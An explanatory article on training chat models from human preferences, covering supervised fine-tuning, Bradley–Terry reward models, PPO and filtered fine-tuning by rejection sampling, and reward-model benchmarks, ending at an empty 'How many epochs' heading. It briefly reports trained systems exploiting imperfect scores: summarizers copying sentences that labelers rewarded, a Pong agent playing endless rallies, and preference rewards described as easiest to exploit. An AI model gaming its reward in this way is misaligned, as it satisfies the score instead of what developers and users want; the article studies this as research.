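# Training a chat model from human preferences with rejection sampling instead of reinforcement learning

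## What the pipeline starts from and what its four stages do

A chat model is a language model that responds to requests, such as for an explanation, a summary or a piece of code. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, they train the same network further, usually on far less data, until it responds to requests the way people want. The best-known method for post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model learns from their comparisons to score answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so its answers score higher.

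A simpler method uses the comparisons and the score without the reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers sample many answers to each prompt from the model, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train the model to reproduce them. Researchers mostly call this rejection sampling, though "filtered fine-tuning" describes it better. Some developers have used it instead of reinforcement learning, and others run it alongside as a baseline.

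### The base model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a document. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports pre-training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. A model with only this training is called a base model.

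To generate text, a program samples from the model. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. Temperature matters for filtering because choosing the best of twenty answers helps little when a low temperature has made them nearly identical.

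Nothing in pre-training makes a model follow a question with an answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and eventually facts about the Gregorian calendar. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

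Base models do worse with instructions. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI asked its base model GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and GPT-3 produced more requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, since such a line on a web page may well belong to a list of similar lines. Users can partly work around the problem by writing a document in which the answer is the likely continuation, for example a few requests with good responses followed by the real request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their labelers preferred the post-trained model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with such a prompt in 71%.

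In that case, OpenAI said post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, and concluded that it mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. Lambert thinks this view holds for light recipes but less well for recent models, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of compute. The view closely fits a single round of filtering, because filtering can only pick answers the model already sometimes produces.

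### One prompt, four stages

The moon-landing request shows what each stage does. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person writes a good short explanation, and developers train the base model to reproduce it, along with thousands of other demonstrations. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but on different text. The model now tends to answer the request instead of extending the list. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces two explanations and a person marks the better one, which makes a preference pair. In the third, developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score and should score the preferred answer in each pair higher. The reward model can then score explanations that nobody has read. In the fourth, the fine-tuned model produces perhaps twenty new explanations, the reward model scores them, and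 developers train the fine-tuned model further on the best.

In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert presents the same path from base model to chat model and calls it "a strong baseline". The lecture suggests generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Developers could also skip the final fine-tuning and show the user the best of, say, twenty answers, which is called best-of-n sampling. This leaves the model unchanged, so it has to generate twenty answers every time a user asks for one, whereas filtered fine-tuning generates them only during training.

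Ouyang and colleagues followed the same first three stages, but for the fourth they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Once the reward model exists, rejection sampling can also continue training with more prompts and computation, without more human judgments. A weakness of both methods is that they push the chat model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

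### The policy and how far it moves

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a complete answer $y$, and the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of sampling that answer. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

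The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one, A, and a poor one, B, and the starting model produces each half the time. If training raises the probability of A to 0.88 and lowers that of B to 0.12, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is $0.88\ln(0.88/0.5) + 0.12\ln(0.12/0.5)$, or about 0.33. If training removed B altogether, the divergence would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the starting model had produced A only once in a hundred times, removing B would give a divergence of $\ln 100$, about 4.6. The divergence is largest when training makes answers common that the starting model almost never produced.

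Those rare answers are also where a reward model is least trustworthy, because few of them appeared in the comparisons that people judged. RLHF therefore usually maximizes the score minus a penalty, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

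$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, with $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives A a probability of 0.88, as in the example above. The penalized score is then about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for no training and 0.65 for a policy that always produces A. So even a perfect optimizer of this objective would leave B, the poor answer, some probability. In practice there are far too many possible answers to compute the solution directly, and PPO is one way to approximate it.

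### PPO in outline

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO on simulated robots and video games. Applied to a chat model, it runs in a loop. The current policy produces an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the answers. A further network, the value model, estimates what score to expect, and the difference between the actual and expected result is called the advantage. The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The next batch of answers comes from the updated policy. Lambert, in the chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the core of the update as

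$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $a_t$ for the token chosen after the text $s_t$, and $\Psi_t$ for how good the choice was. In PPO, $\Psi_t$ is the advantage.

PPO takes several training steps on each batch before it samples again, and this is risky, because the batch describes the policy as it was before the first of those steps. The remedy is clipping. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the policy now, divided by its probability when the program sampled it, and let $\hat{A}_t$ be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

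$$\min\!\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 at sampling and turned out well. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further gains nothing until the next batch. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on the step the average was −0.39, because on one task training ended up far worse than random behavior. Those policies were tiny networks, with two layers of 64 units, so the numbers say little about language models, but they do show why the limit is there.

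Clipping limits how far the policy moves within one batch, but the policy could still move far from the starting model over many batches. The KL penalty, measured from a frozen copy of the starting model, discourages this. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token and gave the reward model's score once, for the whole answer.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists four models that PPO keeps in memory at once: the policy, the frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value model. Filtering needs no value model, and developers can run its sampling, scoring and training as separate jobs, one after another.

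### Sampling while training, or sampling first

The main difference between the two methods is when they update the model. PPO updates it continually during sampling, so each batch reflects the changes made after the last one. Filtering samples all its responses from one fixed version of the model, selects among them, and only then trains the model with ordinary SFT. If an early update makes the model's explanations clearer but too long, the long explanations will appear in the next PPO batch, where the reward model can give them lower scores, whereas in filtering they won't appear until someone starts another round.

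The methods also treat bad answers differently. PPO lowers the probability of an answer that scores below expectation. Filtering discards the answer, and its probability falls only because the probability of the selected answers rises. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes filtered SFT as reward-weighted training with the negative examples removed, and points out that removing them gives the training objective an upper limit, which keeps training stable. An objective that rewards lowering probabilities can keep improving as they approach zero, and can ruin the model in the process. However, the model could have learned quite a lot about what to avoid from the nineteen explanations out of twenty that filtering rejects.

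Developers can narrow both gaps by repeating the filtering in many short rounds and adding a method that uses rejected answers. How much the remaining differences matter depends on the task and the quality of the scores, and must be determined by experiment.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It draws from an easier distribution and accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow the target distribution exactly. Liu and colleagues apply this to language models, using the fine-tuned model as the easier distribution and the penalized optimum $\pi^*$ as the target. They accept an answer with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score available.

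In the two-answer example, with $\beta = 0.5$, the rule always accepts A and accepts B with probability $e^{-2}$, about 0.135. Since the model produces both equally often, A makes up $1/1.135$ of the accepted answers, or 88%, which matches the formula for $\pi^*$. With real answers the procedure is approximate, and Liu and colleagues estimate the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled answers per prompt.

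In papers on chat models, "rejection sampling" usually means a cruder procedure that samples a batch of answers, keeps the best one or few, and discards the rest. It has no random acceptance and no exact target. Lambert's chapter *Rejection Sampling* traces the name to the statistical procedure, with the current model as the sampling distribution, the reward model as the filter, and "high-quality completions" as a loosely defined target. Liu and colleagues show that their rule reduces to keeping only the top answers as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, and they object that this relies on the reward model without any restraint. That objection seems a little strong, because the number of samples is itself a restraint. In the example, the better of two draws is A only 75% of the time, however much one trusts the scores.

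### Whether filtering is reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about what counts as reinforcement learning, and Meta's usage has varied. In 2023 its researchers described PPO and filtering as two reinforcement learning algorithms, but a year later *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contrasted SFT, rejection sampling and direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model) with "more complex reinforcement learning algorithms".

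There is a mathematical case for the broader usage. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SFT on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. A short derivation shows how such a bound arises. Let $\mu$ be the model that produced the samples, and let $R(y)$ be 1 for an answer that passes the filter and 0 otherwise. Since $z \ge 1 + \log z$ for any positive $z$,

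$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}R(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)\right].$$

The left side is what reinforcement learning maximizes. On the right, training can change only the average of $R(y)\log\pi(y)$, and maximizing that is SFT on the answers that passed. The two sides are equal when $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the same, so filtered fine-tuning initially changes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. As the trained model moves away from the one that produced the samples, the bound loosens and the two methods can start to push the model in different directions. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the training examples, and report better results than with plain SFT. Sampling again from the updated model makes the two sides equal again, which is one reason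 to filter in several rounds. The argument applies better to a fixed pass mark, such as a correct answer to a sum, than to "best of twenty", where whether an answer passes depends on the other nineteen.

Whether the pipeline avoids reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on how the term is defined. The narrower definition covers only PPO and similar algorithms, which update the policy from scores as they sample. The broader one also includes filtering, as a simple method that samples less often and learns nothing directly from the responses it rejects.

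## 2017 to 2022: learning a score from human comparisons

Filtering and PPO both need a score for every answer, and for most requests nobody can write a formula for it. The usual way to learn a score from human judgments comes from research on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI then applied it to text, where its first summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which the developers hadn't wanted.

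### Why comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognize but can't easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A system trained on a hand-written reward formula may satisfy the formula without doing what its developers meant. A person can't judge everything the system does either, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict human judgments from a small sample of them, and used its predictions as the reward.

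The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. A typical judgment took three to five seconds. With 700 judgments per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. On Atari games, it used 5,500 judgments and the results were more mixed. Training the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

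Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robotics tasks, where rewards vary widely in scale, but neither was consistently better on Atari. These tests replaced the human judge with a program that used the true reward.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They first asked labelers to rate each text from 1 to 10, but dropped this for practical reasons. Two good labelers would often use the scale differently. Ratings could cluster at 7 and 8, so a careless labeler might pass the quality checks by giving only those scores. Labelers also adjusted their standards as the model changed, so an 8 given late in training meant something different from an 8 given early on. The researchers switched to showing four texts and asking for the best, which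 also let labelers read the prompt once for all four.

### What summarization showed

For simple matters of style, such as continuing a story cheerfully, 5,000 of these choices were enough. Labelers preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Summarization took 60,000 choices, and labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

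However, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The copying was selective. Its summaries began with the post's first three words for 28% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay".

Copying is partly a sensible way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model on each. But labelers also strongly preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human-written summary, although the researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the message better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes this to labelers who wanted to work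 quickly and followed the rule of thumb "if the summary copies, then select it." The reward model had learned the labelers' choices, so filtering with the same score would presumably have favored copied summaries too.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed this largely by managing the labeling better. Ziegler and colleagues had collected labels during training, with a turnaround of about 30 minutes, which made bad work hard to catch in time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues sent out large batches instead. Labelers went through paid training, got regular feedback, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each summary seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

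The project collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. After PPO training on the resulting score, a 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote summaries that people preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, because the PPO-trained models wrote longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. That model, trained only on Reddit, also summarized news articles nearly as well as one fine-tuned on news summaries.

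### From comparisons to a score

The reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a positive strength, and suppose that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. Writing the strength as $e^{r(x,y)}$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

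The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings use the same method to turn the difference between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other.

Training looks for scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. That means maximizing the product of the predicted probabilities of those choices, or equivalently minimizing the average of

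$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores one explanation of the moon landing at 2 and another at 1. From this gap of 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will choose the higher-scored explanation. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the labeler does, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if the labeler chooses the other. A model that gave both the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.27 when the model's order matches the labeler's choice and 0.73 when it doesn't. This magnitude shrinks toward zero as a correct gap widens, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect on training.

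The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction, so the comparisons can't determine where zero lies, and it may lie in a different place for each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but a single shift doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The position of zero doesn't affect choosing the best of twenty answers to one prompt, but keeping the top tenth of answers across all prompts may mostly select answers to prompts whose scores happen to be high.

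Filtering also uses less of the score than PPO does, because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Doubling every score doesn't change which of twenty answers is best, but in the penalized objective behind PPO it has the same effect as halving the weight of the KL penalty.

The network that computes the score starts out as a language model. Normally its last layer turns an internal representation of the text into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the next-token probabilities. Developers replace that layer with one that gives a single number for the whole answer. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the representation has 1,280 entries and the vocabulary 50,257 tokens, so the replacement reduces the last layer from about 64 million weights to 1,280. The new layer's weights start out random, and training usually adjusts the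 rest of the network along with them. If the rest stayed fixed, training would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' representations, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*.

Reward models become more accurate with size and with more data, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion, because it needed much less compute and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable.

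### How the comparisons shape the score

A reward model learns about the kinds of answers that appear in its comparisons, so it matters which models wrote those answers. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the score captured only part of the goal. In Pong, one system learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarization model with labels of the original model's summaries and another with labels they kept collecting as the model changed. Labelers preferred the second model in about two comparisons out of three, although continuing collection made no difference for the simple style tasks. Stiennon and colleagues used a mix of summaries from the current model, earlier models and people in their comparisons.

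In the InstructGPT project, most of the compared answers came from SFT models, and some came from PPO models. Such comparisons suit a single round of filtering better than PPO, because filtering also samples from the SFT model, while PPO needs new comparisons sooner. Even in filtering, the highest-scored of many samples may be unlike any answer that people judged.

The number of answers on screen matters too. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Each pair takes little labeling effort, but the pairs overlap heavily. With nine answers, each one appears in eight pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and giving them the combined weight of one example. This also meant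 running the network only once per answer, instead of once for every pair the answer appears in.

Labelers can't always say which option is better. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that people couldn't compare, and treated a tie as half a vote for each side. The loss for a tie is then lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because someone can click the wrong button however obvious the choice is. The predicted probability of either choice therefore never falls below 5%, which limits the loss from a single wrong label.

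The basic loss also doesn't account for how much better the chosen answer was. Stiennon and colleagues recorded preferences on a nine-point scale of confidence, but their loss used only the direction. For Llama 2, Meta later added the degree of preference to the loss as a margin between the scores. When Stiennon and colleagues discarded low-confidence comparisons, accuracy generally fell, because those comparisons were still useful for training the reward model, though less so than confident ones.

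People often disagree about these choices. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on the best of four texts about 60% of the time and with their labelers about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues, choosing between two summaries, agreed with each other 73% of the time and with their labelers 77% of the time. In the InstructGPT project, the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group whom OpenAI hadn't screened did so 77.3% of the time.

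Disagreement between labelers limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If two labelers agree on 72.6% of pairs and all pairs are equally hard, then each labeler sides with the majority view about 84% of the time, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. A model that always predicted the majority view would therefore match about 84% of individual labels, and fewer if some pairs are much harder than others. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on the labelers they learned from and 69.6% on others, so they had some room to improve, but much less than the gap to 100%. Asking several people about each pair gives cleaner labels. In the summarization project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually preferred to spend the money on new pairs.

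A reward model can also have a stronger bias than its labelers. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model favored the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Filtering with that score would lengthen summaries more than the labelers wanted.

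### AI judges and open reward models

The summarization project took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Asking a language model which answer is better takes less of their time. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) does this with a short prompt containing a conversation, two possible responses, one principle to judge them by, and an instruction to answer with only the letter A or B. The result is an ordinary preference pair, and the reward model trains on it with the same loss as before.

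By 2025, many developers combined human and AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained on the 26 million that passed their checks. People labeled a small part under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labeled more pairs, using prompts that included similar human-labeled examples and showed the two answers in random order.

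The project repeated this eight times. Each time, it trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested the model on the human labels, and looked for new pairs similar to those the model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. It added up to eight similar pairs for each mistake and one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Human labeling stopped after about a million pairs. The developers used trained reward models and language models to decide which labels to trust for the remaining tens of millions.

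The final reward models use the plain loss from the 2017 work. Even so, the 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Better data mattered more here than model size or a more sophisticated loss.

Another approach has a language model write out its judgment, sometimes with reasoning, instead of outputting a scalar. This is common in 2026, though developers treat such scores with some caution. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with eight training stages and no new human annotation. Stages with checkable rewards, such as mathematics and code, come early, and the preference stage comes last because its reward is the easiest to exploit. The preference stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark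 from 38.6% to 53.0%.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers choosing a reward model usually look at how accurately it picks the better response from pairs where the answer is known. RewardBench, from 2024, was the first standard test of this kind, and the best models soon scored above 90%. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising the score from about 80% to above 90% brought no consistent gain on newer benchmarks, and that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or very similar training data.

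*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. The Ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. It tests whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The best in the published table, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1, but scored only 66.3 on judging whether an answer followed precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter.

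Using four answers brings the test closer to best-of-n, which depends only on which answer is ranked first. Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can differ completely in this respect. For example, ten answers form 45 pairs. If a reward model ranks the worst answer first and the other nine in the correct order, it gets 36 pairs right, or 80%, and best-of-ten returns the worst answer. If another model makes nine mistakes, all among the bottom five answers, it also gets 80%, but best-of-ten returns the best answer.

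The evidence that reward model benchmarks predict best-of-n performance is fairly encouraging. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-n gains in mathematics and code. Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results.

For PPO, they call their benchmark a helpful signal, but results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. The top model on the leaderboard may therefore be the wrong choice for a particular policy. *R-Align* (2026) reports a case where benchmark accuracy failed to predict the outcome of training. It used two AI judges with similar benchmark accuracy to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one model kept improving while the other's performance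 collapsed.

A plausible reason for the difference is that best-of-n only needs the reward model to put answers from a fixed model in the right order, which is roughly what a benchmark measures. PPO also responds to the size of the gaps between scores, and it generates new kinds of answers during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that some ranking mistakes don't harm reinforcement learning, and a few even help it, but ordinary accuracy counts them all equally. Its alternative measure, which weights mistakes by the harm they do, usually predicted results after RLHF better than accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

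Not all the evidence fits this pattern. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both are low, and the values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, in which case they could easily be chance. A developer would do better to try a few high-scoring reward models on the actual policy than to trust small differences on any leaderboard.

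### Learning from best-of-n choices

Developers who sample many answers per prompt can also use those batches to make preference data. A judge picks the best of $N$ answers, and either a random other answer or the worst one becomes the rejected answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what score a reward model learns from such pairs.

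Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's answers that are no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the share that are strictly worse. The chance that $y$ wins is the chance that all $N$ samples are no better than $y$, minus the chance that all are strictly worse, or $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$. If the rejected answer is an independent sample from the same model, the Bradley–Terry loss leads to

$$r(y) = \log\frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + c,$$

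where $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ and $c$ is a constant for the prompt. The score is therefore the logarithm of how much more often an answer appears as a winner than as an ordinary sample. It puts answers in the right order, but its scale depends on the model that produced them. When each answer is rare, the formula is close to $(N-1)\log F(y)$ plus a constant. An answer better than 90% of the model's output then leads a median one by 0.59 with $N=2$, by 1.76 with $N=4$, and by 8.8 with $N=16$.

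When the rejected answer comes from the same batch as the chosen one, the chosen answer is always better. Widening the gap between their scores therefore always lowers the loss, so no finite set of scores is optimal. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the scores are kept within a fixed limit, the result still approaches the corresponding formula for independent samples as $N$ grows.

Larger gaps make the order easier to learn from few examples. But with a large $N$, nearly every pair includes one of the best answers, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when they are cheap. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ beat $N=8$ by up to 10 percentage points.

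With real answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 2,048 choices at $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at $N=2$. The larger $N$ needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated answers. Small $N$ was never more accurate in this test, even with plenty of data. The judge was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so the accuracy measures how well the new reward model recovered Skywork's ordering of the answers, which may differ from people's.

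The mix of quality among the sampled answers matters as well as their number. Two answers are easier to tell apart when many of the others fall between them in quality. In a test on safety data, adding low-scoring answers improved the reward model's accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones hurt it substantially. When all the answers are good, it is harder to learn the difference between a harmful answer and an acceptable one.

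## 2020 to 2023: supervised fine-tuning becomes the first stage

A reward model learns very little from a comparison between two useless answers, and base models often answer requests uselessly. If a labeler chose between two lists of requests like the one GPT-3 gave when asked to explain the moon landing, the choice would provide no information about what makes a good explanation. OpenAI's researchers therefore first trained their models to imitate good answers, then collected preferences.

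Filtering needs this first stage too. Suppose a model gives a usable explanation once in a hundred tries. Only about 18% of batches of twenty will contain at least one, so the best explanation in a batch is usually unusable. If SFT raises the rate to one in five, almost 99% of batches will contain at least one.

Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised summarization model to write the first summaries for labelers to compare, and started both the policy and the reward model from it. Of these uses, the supervised model seems to matter least as a starting point for the reward model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started the reward model from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, and found similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or an SFT model.

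SFT also helped OpenAI collect realistic prompts. Customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so labelers had to write the first prompts as well as the answers. OpenAI released a model trained on these in early 2021. Customers' requests to early models like this one then supplied most of the prompts for the reward model and all of the prompts for PPO.

### Turning a conversation into training text

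A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so a program uses a chat template to mark where each speaker's text begins and ends. The template usually has three roles: system (for background instructions), user, and assistant. The program puts a marker naming the role before each message and an end marker after it. To get an answer, the program adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn and lets the model generate until it produces the end marker. Model families use different markers, and Lambert warns that even a small mismatch between template and tokenizer can break training.

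The loss is the cross-entropy from pre-training, with a mask. Let $z_t$ be the $t$-th token of the formatted conversation, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the token belongs to an answer and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}).$$

The model still reads the masked tokens as context, but it gets no credit for predicting them. It learns to answer requests, and doesn't learn to write them. Here is an example with invented probabilities, for a model at the start of SFT:

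| Part of the sequence | Mask | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening markers and the question "Who first walked on the moon?" | 0 | not counted | not counted |
| "Neil" | 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| "Armstrong" | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| "." | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| End-of-turn marker | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The average loss is 0.84, and more than two thirds of the total comes from the end marker. This model already predicts the answer well and mainly has to learn to stop after giving it.

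In longer conversations, developers compute the loss either on every assistant answer or only on the last. Lambert gives typical fine-tuning settings of 256 sequences per batch and a learning rate of about $10^{-5}$, compared with 1,024 to 2,048 sequences and $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pre-training.

### How many epochs

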